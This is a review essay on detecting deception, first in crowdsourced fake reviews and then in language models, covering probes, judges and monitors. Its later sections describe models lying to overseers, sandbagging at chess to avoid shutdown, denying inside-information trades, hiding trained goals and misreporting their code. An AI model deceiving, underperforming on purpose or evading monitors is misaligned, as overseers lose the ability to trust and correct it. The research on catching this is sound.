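Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011), in *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*, took 400 honest five-star reviews from TripAdvisor and collected 400 fake reviews from crowd workers. Both sets covered the same 20 Chicago hotels. According to *Estimating the Prevalence of Deception in Online Review Communities* (2012), each worker received $1 and a link to the hotel's website, and had to write a convincing review as a satisfied customer. The researchers discarded anything under 150 characters.

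They later added 800 negative reviews, with fakes again written by crowd workers and honest reviews taken from six travel sites. People who tried to spot the fakes were right 57% of the time for positive reviews and 61% for negative ones, according to Papantoniou and colleagues. Trained classifiers have reached about 90% accuracy.

But in this collection, every lie came from a paid worker who was following instructions, and every truth came from a traveller who had chosen to post a review. Suppose a classifier correctly identifies 90% of the crowd workers' writing and 90% of the travellers' writing but can't detect lying. It will still classify 90% of the collection correctly as fake or honest. If researchers then give it 100 honest and 100 fake reviews, all by crowd workers, it will label 90 of each group fake and be right half the time.

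Soldner, Kleinberg and Johnson (2021), in *Confounds and Overestimations in Fake Review Detection*, measured how much this matters. They asked people on the crowdsourcing site Prolific to write honest or fake reviews of smartphones, and added Amazon reviews that they assumed were honest. Phone owners wrote some of the fake reviews and non-owners wrote the rest. The table shows how often a classifier told different kinds of review apart.

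| Honest reviews | Fake reviews | Accuracy, positive reviews | Accuracy, negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific, owners | Prolific, owners | 60% | 70% |
| Prolific, owners | Prolific, non-owners | 66% | 74% |
| Amazon, owners | Prolific, owners | 87% | 84% |

The classifier was about as good at telling honest Prolific reviews from honest Amazon ones, where nobody was supposed to be lying, so most of its success in the bottom row probably came from recognising the source. One of its strongest clues, the word "smartphone", was more common in Prolific reviews than in Amazon ones even when both were honest. The word therefore became a sign of lying when the fake reviews came from Prolific and the honest ones from Amazon.

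Soldner and colleagues acknowledge that some of the Amazon reviews may have been fake, since sellers can get around the "verified purchase" label. Fake reviews would blur the difference between lies and truths in the bottom row, but they wouldn't explain why two sets of supposedly honest reviews were so easy to tell apart.

How well the liar knows the product also matters. Soldner and colleagues describe an earlier study in which a classifier distinguished honest reviews from reviews of products the writer had never used, though not very well. It did no better than chance when people lied about products they knew.

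Lack of experience may not affect pronouns the same way in every setting. Fake hotel reviews used "I" more than honest ones, although their writers hadn't stayed at the hotel. Among positive fake reviews of smartphones, people who had never owned the phone used "I" less than owners did. We can't tell from the hotel reviews alone whether the extra "I"s came from lying, from the instruction to sound like a satisfied customer, or from some habit of crowd workers.

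Despite these problems, Loconte and colleagues found that 74 of the 289 reports had used the hotel reviews. Much of the research on automated lie detection therefore relies on texts in which the effects of lying can't be separated from those of the data source.

### Cues in 14 collections

Velutharambath and Klinger brought together 14 English collections, with about 164,000 texts, and calculated how strongly each of LIWC's word categories correlated with lying in each collection. The table shows the results for seven of them, converted to effect sizes (*d*). A positive number means that words in the category were more frequent in lies.

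| Collection | Source of the lies | "I", "me", "my" | Number of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | Crowd workers | 0.70 | −0.04 |
| Book reviews, 2014 | Fake Amazon reviews | −0.85 | −0.04 |
| Book reviews, 2018 | Fake Amazon reviews and crowd workers | 0.32 | −0.26 |
| Essays from the US and India | People arguing against their own view | −0.26 | −0.45 |
| Reviews of many products | Reviewers identified as deceptive | 0.35 | −0.38 |
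| Radio quiz | Panellists inventing news stories | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| Diplomacy | Players deceiving one another | 0.23 | 0.46 |

Velutharambath and Klinger counted first-person singular pronouns as a sign of lying in 8 of the 14 collections and as a sign of truth in some of the others. Two of the eight are doubtful. The count seems to include DecOp, a collection of 2,500 opinions on subjects such as euthanasia and cannabis, but a later analysis of the same texts found that "I" was a sign of truth. Another of the eight contains reviews of hotels and appliances, and the paper's text and table are inconsistent about whether 451 of its 1,492 reviews are the truthful ones or the lies.

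The contrast between the hotel reviews and the essays is not new evidence of a reversal, because Papantoniou and colleagues had found it in the same hotel reviews and American essays. The contrast between the two sets of book reviews is more surprising, since both come largely from Amazon and they even share 62 reviews. (The paper's text gives the strong result for truth to the 2018 set, but its table has it under 2014.)

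The choice of honest reviews could explain the reversal. According to Soldner and colleagues, the earlier collection took its fake reviews from cases that journalists had exposed, and its honest ones from reviews of books by famous authors such as Stephen King and Arthur Conan Doyle, which nobody would need to promote with fakes. People may say "I" more when they review a classic they have loved for years than when they review a new book, whether or not they are honest. A classifier could also do well by recognising which books people were reviewing. For the 2018 collection, crowd workers wrote both honest and fake reviews of the same books, which makes this shortcut harder.

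Length also reverses direction. Lies were longer than truths in the radio quiz and in Diplomacy, but shorter in the essays, the 2018 book reviews and the reviews of many products. Hancock and colleagues also found longer lies in typed conversations, where the liar had a partner to persuade, as in Diplomacy. The radio panellists had to make a false news story entertaining as well as believable.

"She" and "he" were more consistent cues. They were more common in lies in most of the collections, as expected if liars distance themselves, though the differences were often too small to be useful.

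### Training on one collection and testing on another

Velutharambath and Klinger then trained a classifier on each collection and tested it on all the others. They made each classifier by fine-tuning RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million parameters, which means training it further on labelled examples from the collection. For most collections, the classifier trained on other texts from the same collection did best. When the training and test collections differed, classifiers did better if the material was similar, such as two sets of reviews or two sets of opinions.

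The scores are easy to misread. Velutharambath and Klinger report F1, which combines the share of flagged texts that are lies (precision) with the share of lies that the classifier flags (recall). A classifier that calls everything a lie has perfect recall, and its precision equals the share of lies in the collection, *p*. Its score is therefore

$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

or 0.67 when half the texts are lies. A classifier trained on the hotel and appliance reviews scored 0.66 on Ott and colleagues' hotel reviews, half of which are lies, so it did no better by this measure than calling every review fake.

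In the other direction, a classifier trained on Ott and colleagues' reviews scored 0.76 on the hotel and appliance reviews. Whether that is a good score again depends on the disputed labels. Calling every hotel and appliance review a lie would score 0.46 if 30% of them are lies and 0.82 if 70% are.

Accuracy can be misleading when lies are rare. A classifier that labeled every message from Diplomacy as true was 95% accurate, but its F1 for lies was zero because it found none of them.

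Some cues probably kept their direction while others vanished or reversed. As with the televised appeals for missing relatives, results near chance don't mean that every cue reversed.

### Lies defined by the writer's belief

Researchers can also avoid errors from data collection by giving people the same task, then labeling their texts by what they believe. Velutharambath and colleagues did this in three collections called DEFABEL. The writers argued for factual claims, such as that camels store water in their humps. An argument counted as deceptive if the writer didn't believe the claim, even if it was true.

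In the first collection, German speakers wrote arguments for claims the researchers had assigned, then reported whether they believed those claims. This produced 643 deceptive and 388 honest arguments. But arguing for a claim can change a person's mind, so an argument that was deceptive when written could be labeled honest.

The second design made this less likely. Participants chose the statement they believed most strongly from a list of ten. They confirmed and explained their choice, then wrote one argument for the statement and one for its opposite, in random order. To raise the stakes, the researchers promised a bonus for convincing arguments and said the texts would appear in a public forum. This produced 968 arguments in German and 804 in English, half of them deceptive.

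No cue was significantly related to lying in any of the three collections. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* also analysed four older English collections and found weak but significant cues that varied from one collection to another. For example, LIWC has an "authentic" score, which is meant to reflect how honest and unguarded a text sounds. High scores were associated with truth in two sets of opinions, but with lies in single-sentence statements and in people's accounts of their plans for the coming week.

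A varied vocabulary was a sign of lying in three of the older collections, although theories of mental effort predict the opposite. Text length could explain some of this. Longer texts usually have a smaller share of different words because common words recur, and the lies in the two sets of opinions were shorter than the truths.

The absence of significant cues in DEFABEL is evidence against strong cues but not against cues of ordinary size. Velutharambath, Wührl and Klinger (2024), in *How Entangled is Factuality and Deception in German?*, tested 128 cues in the first German collection. Thirteen were significant at the usual level, where chance alone would produce about six, but none remained significant after a strict correction for the number of tests. With that correction, a cue would need an effect of about 0.29 to have an 80% chance of reaching significance. A cue with an effect of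 0.10, the median in DePaulo and colleagues' synthesis, would have about a 2% chance.

The classifiers are better evidence, since they can combine many weak cues. They performed close to chance on the second German collection and the English one, and worse than random guessing on held-out topics from the first German collection. The same kinds of classifiers scored between 0.7 and 0.8 on DecOp, where guessing would give about 0.5. So they can detect strong differences between truths and lies, though a few hundred texts may be too few to learn from many weak cues.

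### Are short arguments too hard a case?

DEFABEL may be weak evidence about lies in general. An argument about camels contains no personal memory, so a truth-teller has no sights or sounds to recall. The liar doesn't have to invent an event and keep the story consistent, and can use the same arguments as a sincere believer. Nobody's reputation or freedom depends on the result. Velutharambath and colleagues accept much of this. They suggest that persuasive writing may make it hard to tell a liar from a debater, and they don't claim that their results extend to emotional or high-stakes lies.

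The reply is convincing for alibis and interviews. Verschuere and colleagues found that readers could often recognise true alibis by their level of detail. This cue has little to do with whether someone believes a claim about camels.

But short texts and low stakes can't be the whole explanation, because classifiers did well on DecOp, which has both. Its texts average 65 words and punctuation marks, compared with 90 in the English DEFABEL collection, and they also argue for or against a position. People may write differently when they argue against their own moral convictions than when they argue against a factual belief, such as one about camels.

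Alternatively, the classifiers may have recognised which position a text argued for rather than whether its writer was lying. Suppose that 80% of the writers favour legal cannabis and everyone writes one argument for it and one against. Then 80% of the arguments in favour are honest and 80% of those against are lies, so a classifier that recognises only the position will be right 80% of the time. Velutharambath and colleagues tested their classifiers on topics that weren't in the training data, so this shortcut would have to carry over from one topic to another, perhaps through words about rights and personal choice. They suspect that a regularity of this kind helped on DecOp, but didn't identify it. For DEFABEL, they had chosen claims on which opinion was divided, which makes the shortcut less useful.

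### Language models as judges of human lies

A large language model can judge a text without training on a particular collection, so it might avoid learning that collection's peculiarities. Miah and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o and two smaller models. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy with no examples and with up to ten labelled examples, and the accuracy of the better smaller model after fine-tuning on the text.

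| Collection | GPT-4o, no examples | GPT-4o, with examples | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials | 68% | 80% | 75% |
| Interviews about liked and disliked people | 52% | 56% | 67% |
| Hotel reviews | 59% | 75% | 92% |
| Smartphone reviews, all from Prolific | 64% | 64% | 74% |

Without examples, GPT-4o was no better on the hotel reviews than on smartphone reviews from a single source. Examples improved its accuracy by 16 points on the hotel reviews but hardly at all on the smartphone reviews. Miah and colleagues suggest that a few well-chosen examples may be enough to teach a model patterns specific to a collection. About seven of the ten reviews most similar to a fake hotel review were also fake, so the fakes resemble one another. The gap in accuracy between hotel and smartphone reviews was largest after fine-tuning, as one would expect if the fine-tuned model had learned to recognise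 crowd workers.

The models' explanations suggest that they also apply familiar cues where these don't work. In the interviews, Llama 3.1 listed vagueness as a reason for 16 of its judgements and classified all 16 statements as lies, but 11 were true. People often speak vaguely about friends and acquaintances without meaning to deceive.

Language models judged most of the arguments in DEFABEL to be truthful. Velutharambath and colleagues told the models that the writer's intention mattered more than factual accuracy, but the models' explanations relied heavily on whether a claim seemed correct. Mistral, one of the smaller models, judged four arguments about camels to be truthful, including two that their writers didn't believe. It described the claim that the humps store fat as accurate, and also the claim that they store water.

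Changing the instructions mainly changed which kind of error the models made. When asked for step-by-step reasoning, the smaller models labeled more texts as lies, including more true ones. The larger models, GPT-4o and a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, were less sensitive to the wording but not much more accurate. No setup worked consistently across the collections.

Loconte and colleagues' meta-analysis found similar results on a larger scale. The 3,653 classifiers it combined had an average accuracy of 74.4%. Large language models were 1.2 percentage points less accurate than simple statistical classifiers, while smaller language models, which researchers usually fine-tune, were 3.5 points more accurate. Only 12 reports had tested large language models, mostly by giving them instructions without further training.

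Testing on a different collection reduced accuracy by 4.7 points on average. That drop seems small compared with the failures in *UNIDECOR*, but the new collection can be very similar to the old one, such as another set of reviews. Loconte and colleagues cite studies in which accuracy fell to chance when the kind of lie changed, for instance from lies about opinions to lies about intentions. Only 24% of the classifiers in their wider review had been tested on a different collection.

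Loconte and colleagues finished searching the literature in March 2025, so none of these tests includes the far more capable models of 2026. A stronger model could do better where a text contains a subtle contradiction or a false claim about a real hotel, but not where an honest writer and a liar might have written the same words.

A fair test of newer models needs new texts, because the hotel reviews have been online for more than a decade and a model may have seen their labels in training. Every source should supply both lies and truths, and opposing positions should be equally common among the lies and among the truths. Researchers should also report results for each collection separately, because a high average could hide a collection on which the model is wrong more often than right.

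## Tests of lie detection on language models

Researchers can ask a language model the same question a hundred times, with and without a reason to lie, and record what it computes as it answers, which they can't do with a murder suspect. But they often can't tell whether the model believed what it said, and so whether a false answer was a lie.

### What counts as a lie

Most researchers count a model's statement as a lie if the model believes it to be false. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) uses this definition, as does Liars' Bench (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025), a collection of lies and truths told by language models that many later tests use.

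The definition does not require that the speaker want to be believed. EleutherAI, a research group that entered a lie-detection competition in 2026, gives an example from Liars' Bench. The model says that Ankara is in Turkey, announces that it will give a deceptive answer for the exercise, and then says that Ankara is in Luxembourg. Liars' Bench treats the reply as deceptive, even though it would not deceive anyone who read all of it.

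The definition also leaves out deception by true statements. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models can reliably mislead without saying anything false, which a detector of false statements isn't designed to catch.

To find out what a model believes, researchers usually ask it in a neutral setting. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), for example, counts a reply as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judges correctly. Comparing a model's statements with its own beliefs separates honesty from accuracy. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) also separates the two, and found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest.

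### How researchers get models to lie

The easiest way to get lies from a language model for these tests is to tell it to lie. Cooney and colleagues collected about 5,000 answers to trivia questions, using 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying. Half of the prompts for lying also told the model to stick to its story if challenged.

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues used role play, a less direct method. They gave three models 15 personas whose beliefs contradict the facts. One was an astronomer who follows Ptolemy. They asked this persona whether the Earth travels around the Sun once a year.

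Other researchers give the model a goal that a lie would serve. In a widely used scenario, the model acts as a trading bot, receives a confidential tip and may trade on it. Its manager then asks whether it had inside information. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) told a model playing chess that it would be shut down if its rating rose too high. The model chose a bad move, then stood by it when asked to reconsider.

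The last method is to train a falsehood into the model. Researchers use the term "model organisms" for models deliberately trained to have faults. Cooney and colleagues trained some models to assume that the user was a woman but to deny knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate into French a sentence about a trip to the bakery, one of these models used the feminine forms, which is evidence that it held the belief it denied.

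### Why the labels are doubtful

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack trustworthy examples of the deception that worries them most, in which a model deliberately creates a false belief to achieve a goal.

A model trained to say something false may be doing so only by reflex. Smith and colleagues compare this to a dog that whines at the door as if it needs to go out, then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to fool its owner, or it may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. An experimenter could test this by seeing whether the dog gives up when the owner is obviously sceptical. Similarly, if a model is trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice, a single wrong answer can't show whether it is trying to deceive her.

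Role play may not be deception, because an actor's lines aren't lies. When Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a prompt from the MASK benchmark about a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the president, it wrote stage directions about its own posture. When asked who would write prompts like these, the model often guessed an AI safety researcher.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues used a system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) to tell Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. Telling Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have this effect. If the first prompt changed the model's belief about its identity, "I am Qwen" was a mistake rather than a lie.

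Even answers that look like natural lies may not be attempts to deceive. In an early version of one Liars' Bench test, a user asked a multiple-choice question about viruses, said that the right answer would help build a bioweapon, and demanded a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. It may have been trying to refuse within the required format, since someone who wanted the user to believe the wrong answer wouldn't add that explanation.

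Smith and colleagues agree that detecting known falsehoods is easier than detecting deceptive intent, because examples are easier to produce. But researchers still have to establish what the model believes when it answers. They could look for an admission in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, but their collection would then leave out any lie the model didn't admit there.

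Cooney and colleagues point out that this is circular, since showing that a model secretly believes something is already a form of lie detection. Researchers can include only the model lies that somebody can expose, much as the studies of televised appeals by killers could include only the killers who were caught.

### Three kinds of detector

Some detectors only read the text. Usually another language model acts as a judge, with or without access to the chain of thought.

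Other tests ask the model follow-up questions, such as "Did you lie?" In *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023), Pacchiardi and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions unrelated to the suspected lie and trained a classifier on the answers. The classifier learned only from GPT-3.5's lies and truths, but it also worked on other models and on lies produced in other ways. Cooney and colleagues report that it had an AUC of 0.76 on lies that served a goal. The AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random lie above a random truth, so guessing gives 0.5.

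A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. A linear probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results.

An AUC clearly below 0.5 is equivalent to a reversed cue, because the detector ranks truths as more suspicious than lies. A score only slightly below 0.5 is usually due to chance, since with 200 lies and 200 truths, a useless detector will score between 0.44 and 0.56 about 95% of the time.

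### Probes that got negation backwards

The clearest early reversal came from adding the word "not" to statements. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt a probe by Azaria and Mitchell that was meant to detect whether a model took a statement to be true. They trained it on activations from Meta's LLaMA 30b for simple statements about subjects such as animals and cities, then tested it on a subject left out of the training data. The table shows the probe's accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing.

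| Layer of the model | Scientific facts | Negated facts | Negated statements about companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 83% | 41% | 56% |
| Fourth from last | 82% | 37% | 46% |
| Eighth from last | 81% | 37% | 43% |

The probe worked on a new subject but was wrong more often than right about negated facts. The results for companies are less clear. With 550 negated statements, guessing would usually give an accuracy between 46% and 54%, so only the 43% result is clearly below chance. The probe on the last layer did slightly better than chance.

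A toy example shows how a probe can reverse. Suppose the model's activations include two numbers, *x* and *y*. The first, *x*, is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The second, *y*, is 2 if the things mentioned belong together, as "earth", "orbit" and "sun" do, and −2 if they don't.

| Statement | True? | *x* | *y* | Probe's score, *x* + 2*y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The earth orbits the sun | Yes | 1 | 2 | 5 |
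| The earth orbits the moon | No | −1 | −2 | −5 |
| The earth doesn't orbit the moon | Yes | 1 | −2 | −3 |
| The earth doesn't orbit the sun | No | −1 | 2 | 3 |

In the first two rows, *x* and *y* always agree, so training a probe on affirmative statements can't show whether *x* or *y* represents truth. One common method weights each number by how much its average differs between true and false statements. It gives *y* twice the weight of *x*, so the probe gets every affirmative statement right and every negated one wrong.

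More generally, if *x* is ±*a* and *y* is ±*b*, this probe separates true from false affirmative statements by $2(a^2 + b^2)$ and negated ones by $2(a^2 - b^2)$. It reverses on negated statements when *b* is larger than *a*. If the training data contain as many negated statements as affirmative ones, the differences in *y* cancel out, and the probe uses only *x*.

Levinstein and Herrmann tried adding negated statements to the training data, but accuracy on negated facts rose to just 53–60%. That may be because they added only 550 negated statements to about 16,000 affirmative ones, so a probe that relied on *y* would still have been right about nearly all its training data. Marks and Tegmark (2024) and Bürger and colleagues (2024) later trained probes on both affirmative and negated versions of the same facts.

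### When the true answer breaks a rule

Balancing the training data in this way leaves in other things that usually accompany truth. Von Klinski, Bürger and colleagues tested whether probes confuse truth with obedience. They asked a model to give 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", broke the rule and the false one, "[11]", followed it. A probe trained on affirmative and negated facts had an AUC of only 0.11.

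In one of two similar tests, a game rewarded wrong answers until the model's most likely next answer was a wrong one. In the other, the model played someone who privately held a false belief but didn't have to express it.

They also used their 15 personas in two setups. In the first, true answers followed an ordinary prompt and false answers followed a persona prompt, so a probe could succeed just by recognising the prompt. In the second, both kinds of answer followed the same persona prompt. The table gives AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

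| What the probe learned from | Personas, different prompts | Personas, same prompt | False answer more likely | Persona believes false answer | True answer breaks rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative and negated facts | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Role play with a reason to lie | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
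| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Paired honest and dishonest chat replies | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Facts, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first five probes come from earlier research, and all of them ranked false answers as more honest than true ones when telling the truth broke a rule. Developers train models both to be honest and to follow instructions, so an honest answer is usually an obedient one too. Von Klinski and colleagues trained the last probe on data that included questions where the system prompt required the wrong answer, so it learned to separate truth from obedience.

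The researchers designed that probe's training data to avoid these mistakes, so its perfect scores on the last three tests are not surprising. Its result on the personas is more impressive, but von Klinski and colleagues expect other confusions they haven't found. On Gemma 4 31B, the probe that uses "Did you lie?" was nearly perfect on all three special tests but scored 0.17 on the personas with the same prompt.

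Whether an AUC of 0.17 is a reversal depends on whose beliefs define a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues call an answer a lie if it contradicts what the model says as its default, helpful assistant. A lie could instead be defined by the beliefs of the character, so that a model playing a flat-earther lies when it says the Earth is round. That definition would swap every label in this test and change the AUC from 0.17 to 0.83, with no change to the probe or the model.

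The researchers inserted the answers in these tests, and in three of the tests they deliberately made truth conflict with something else. The results are good evidence of what the probes respond to, but they don't show how often a model's own lies would produce the same reversal.

### Results across kinds of lie

Most detectors become less accurate on unfamiliar lies, but they don't rate lies as more truthful than honest statements. In Liars' Bench, Cooney and colleagues report that detectors based on unrelated questions and those based on linear probes both performed close to chance in many settings.

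The linear probes follow a design by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), who trained a probe on facts that a model stated under instructions to be honest or dishonest. They reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies while flagging 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney and colleagues found a mistake in the published code that sets the cut-off for flagging a reply. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73% of deceptive replies in their replication.

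Anthropic's 2025 comparison of methods, *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, had more encouraging results. According to a summary of the paper, asking models to classify statements gave AUCs of 0.82 to 0.88 across five test settings. Even models trained to lie could recognise their own lies when asked separately.

Cooney and colleagues then compared prompted lies with lies trained into models. Hopkins and colleagues trained Gemma 3 models to recognise half of the types of lie in their study and tested them on the other half. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) compares probes trained on other data with probes trained on the scenario they were tested on. The table combines the results.

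| Detector | Easier test | AUC | Harder test | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | Prompted lies | 0.91 | Trained-in lies | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | Prompted lies | 0.87 | Trained-in lies | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | Prompted lies | 0.93 | Trained-in lies | 0.62 |
| Fine-tuned Gemma 3 | Familiar kinds of lie | 0.95 | New kinds of lie | 0.70–0.75 |
| Probe, insider trading (Confirm) | Trained on this scenario | 0.94 | Trained on other data | 0.87 |
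| Probe, insider trading (Report) | Trained on this scenario | 0.95 | Trained on other data | 0.71 |
| Probe, deliberate underperformance | Trained on this scenario | 0.87 | Trained on other data | 0.61 |

The last three rows show that the activations contained enough information to detect the lies, but the weights learned on other data didn't transfer. No score in the table is below 0.5. Five deception probes in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) also scored above 0.5, between 0.57 and 0.72, on a mixture of unfamiliar data. An average over a mixture could still hide a few kinds of lie that a probe ranks backwards.

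A poorly chosen cut-off can make a detector look worse than it is. On the trained-in lies, the Goldowsky-Dill probe had an AUC of 0.75 but an average accuracy on lies and truths of only 52%. Its scores still tended to be higher for lies, but the cut-off, which Cooney and colleagues had set using ordinary conversations, didn't suit these models. Their baseline was different, like that of a speaker who always seems nervous, but the cue had not reversed direction.

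A judge that read the chain of thought did best on the trained-in lies, with 82% accuracy. However, Cooney and colleagues kept only lies for which the chain of thought revealed the true belief, so the test favoured this judge.

Faulty labels could also explain part of the decline. When Hopkins and colleagues asked GPT-5 to check their labels, about a quarter changed. If a random quarter of the labels in a test were wrong, a detector's measured AUC would fall from 0.95 to about 0.73. The researchers used the checked labels in their main experiments, so fewer errors should remain. Random errors on this scale would also weaken a detector's results but not reverse them.

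Hopkins and colleagues think their detectors learned the surface form of each kind of lie. A detector trained on a model's false claims that it couldn't do one task could also detect deliberate mistakes in chess, where the model again understates its ability. Detectors trained on factual lies didn't transfer to role play.

### Clear reversals in a competition

In July 2026, Aletheia's Quest, the competition that EleutherAI entered, tested detectors on three families of models and two hidden datasets, Iris and Notus. One of the organisers' own detectors, a "Did you lie?" probe, scored 0.34 on Iris and 0.71 on Notus when tested on Gemma 3. If half of the 400 conversations in each dataset contained lies, guessing would be very unlikely to produce either score. The probe therefore ranked Gemma's answers backwards on Iris and correctly on Notus. Several other baselines scored between 0.46 and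 0.50, which is not evidence of a reversal.

EleutherAI later ran five of its own linear probes on 28 datasets. Each probe did very well on some datasets but was reversed on at least one, scoring significantly worse than chance. The second result is weaker than it sounds, because a useless probe would score that badly on at least one of 28 datasets about half the time. But together with the results of von Klinski and colleagues, it suggests that reversals are a regular problem for such probes.

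### Training on many more lies

More varied training data may solve much of the problem. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on up to 152,980 conversations of 28 types. In most of the lies, the model contradicted something earlier in the conversation, for instance by denying that it had just given a wrong answer. Researchers can label such a lie without investigating the particular model's beliefs.

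The researchers then tested the probes on lies that a reader couldn't identify from the conversation. In one test, they kept multiple-choice questions that a model had answered the same way in all ten tries, then added a hint pointing to a different answer. When the model followed the hint, it gave an answer it presumably believed to be false. The best probes were nearly perfect on all but the smallest models. A probe that tracked compliance with the prompt instead of honesty would probably have ranked these answers backwards.

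Another test used politically sensitive questions on which Chinese models often repeat their government's position. All four types of probe scored at least 0.98, except on the smallest model.

The hidden-goal test can be compared with earlier work because seven of its eight models came from Cooney and colleagues. Each model denied having various goals, including the one it had. The new probes scored between 0.90 and 0.997 on five models, 0.81 and 0.83 on two more, and 0.63 on the last, which was supposed to underperform secretly at mathematics. When the conversation included an example of it doing so, the score rose to 0.93. Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that without the example, the model didn't believe it had the goal.

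The researchers trained the eighth model themselves. It steered business customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs but behaved normally with users of the free service. The probe's AUC for the model's false denials was 0.997 with business customers and 0.75 with free users. At a cut-off that flagged 2% of honest denials, the probe caught 94% of the false ones with business customers and 2% with free users. The model may have no such goal in its role with free users, in which case its denial there isn't a lie.

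These results are much better than earlier ones, but the hidden-goal test included only the clearer cases, where a chain-of-thought monitor gave the same result as the label. The probes also did little better than asking the model directly. When the researchers asked the model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities of its possible replies, the median AUC on the hidden goals was 0.91, the same as for the best type of probe.

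### Detecting a lie without a cue

A judge that only reads text can detect lies better than chance even when the lies and the true replies have identical wording. EleutherAI chose 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, then paired every question with the same reply, a polite "I don't know". The reply was a lie for the first 60 questions and true for the others. Three judges from different model families had AUCs between 0.66 and 0.76, where 0.5 is chance.

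They could do this because language models are trained on largely the same text and so can answer many of the same questions. Whether one judge could itself answer a question predicted whether the reply was a lie, with an AUC of about 0.82. A judge's success therefore doesn't show that the model's wording changes when it lies.

Much less is known about the wording of models' lies. EleutherAI reported what it calls anecdotal evidence that models could deny a true statement immediately but sometimes hedged at length before asserting something false. If the pattern is real, it resembles the tentative language of killers in televised appeals and is the opposite of what Hauch found in human lies overall, which contained slightly fewer tentative words than truthful statements.

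The length of a lie may depend mostly on how researchers produce it. In the competition's practice data, one model lied with the single word "False", while another said that Somalia was a delicious type of pasta. A detector that learned from the first model that lies are short could easily fail on the second.

None of these experiments shows a true reversal in the length, hedging, detail or emotion of models' lies, because none compares these features in the same model's lies and truths across settings. Markowitz and colleagues have used hotel reviews to compare false text by people and by language models, but such reviews can't show how a model's lies differ from its truths. A language model has never stayed in a hotel, so it has no honest reviews.

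The signs of lying in language models may not match those in humans. Reality monitoring predicts less sensory detail in lies because truth-tellers remember sights and sounds, but a language model has no such memories of a holiday, whether its account is true or false. There is also little reason to expect fear of being caught to affect a model's choice of words as it might affect a suspect's.

One measurable feature of the text, the probability the model assigned to its answer, reversed direction between settings in von Klinski and colleagues' experiments. When they compared true answers under an ordinary prompt with false answers under a persona prompt, the true answer was more probable in 83% of pairs. In the game that rewarded wrong answers, the false answer was more probable every time. However, the user in that game had just stated the correct answer, so the false one was very unlikely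 to deceive anyone.

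## What unstable cues mean for monitoring AI systems

A monitor watches an AI system and flags anything that looks wrong. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a typical arrangement in which one model reviews the actions another takes and the reasoning it writes while planning them. Some monitors check what the system did, while others rely on a cue such as hedging, the length of an answer or a probe's score. Cue-based monitors work only if the cue points the same way in ordinary use as in testing.

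### An argument from people to machines

The argument for distrusting a cue's direction has three premises and a conclusion:

- Researchers validate a monitor on lies that they know how to produce.
- The lies that matter may come from a different model, task or training history.
- In people, changes like these can reverse a cue.
- Therefore, nobody should assume that the direction found in testing will hold in use.

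The conclusion doesn't predict a reversal. It only makes the direction something to check.

Researchers use prompts or training to produce nearly all the lies they test monitors on. Occasionally someone catches a lie that nobody asked for. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, had misreported numbers in its own code. But a few such cases aren't enough to validate a monitor.

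Models also change from one version to the next. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than the company's other recent models. It more often followed instructions to lie when it judged the lie fairly harmless.

A change in the mix of lies a model tells could reverse a cue even if nothing else changed. Suppose a cue has an effect of +0.5 for lies that serve the model's own goal and −0.5 for lies it tells on instruction. If 20% of its lies are on instruction, the average effect is +0.3. If a new version follows instructions more readily and that share rises to 70%, the average becomes −0.2.

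### Does evidence about people apply?

A critic could object that human cues to deception have causes that language models lack. A model has no pulse to quicken or throat to tighten, and it may not find lying harder than telling the truth, so these cues need not appear in models at all.

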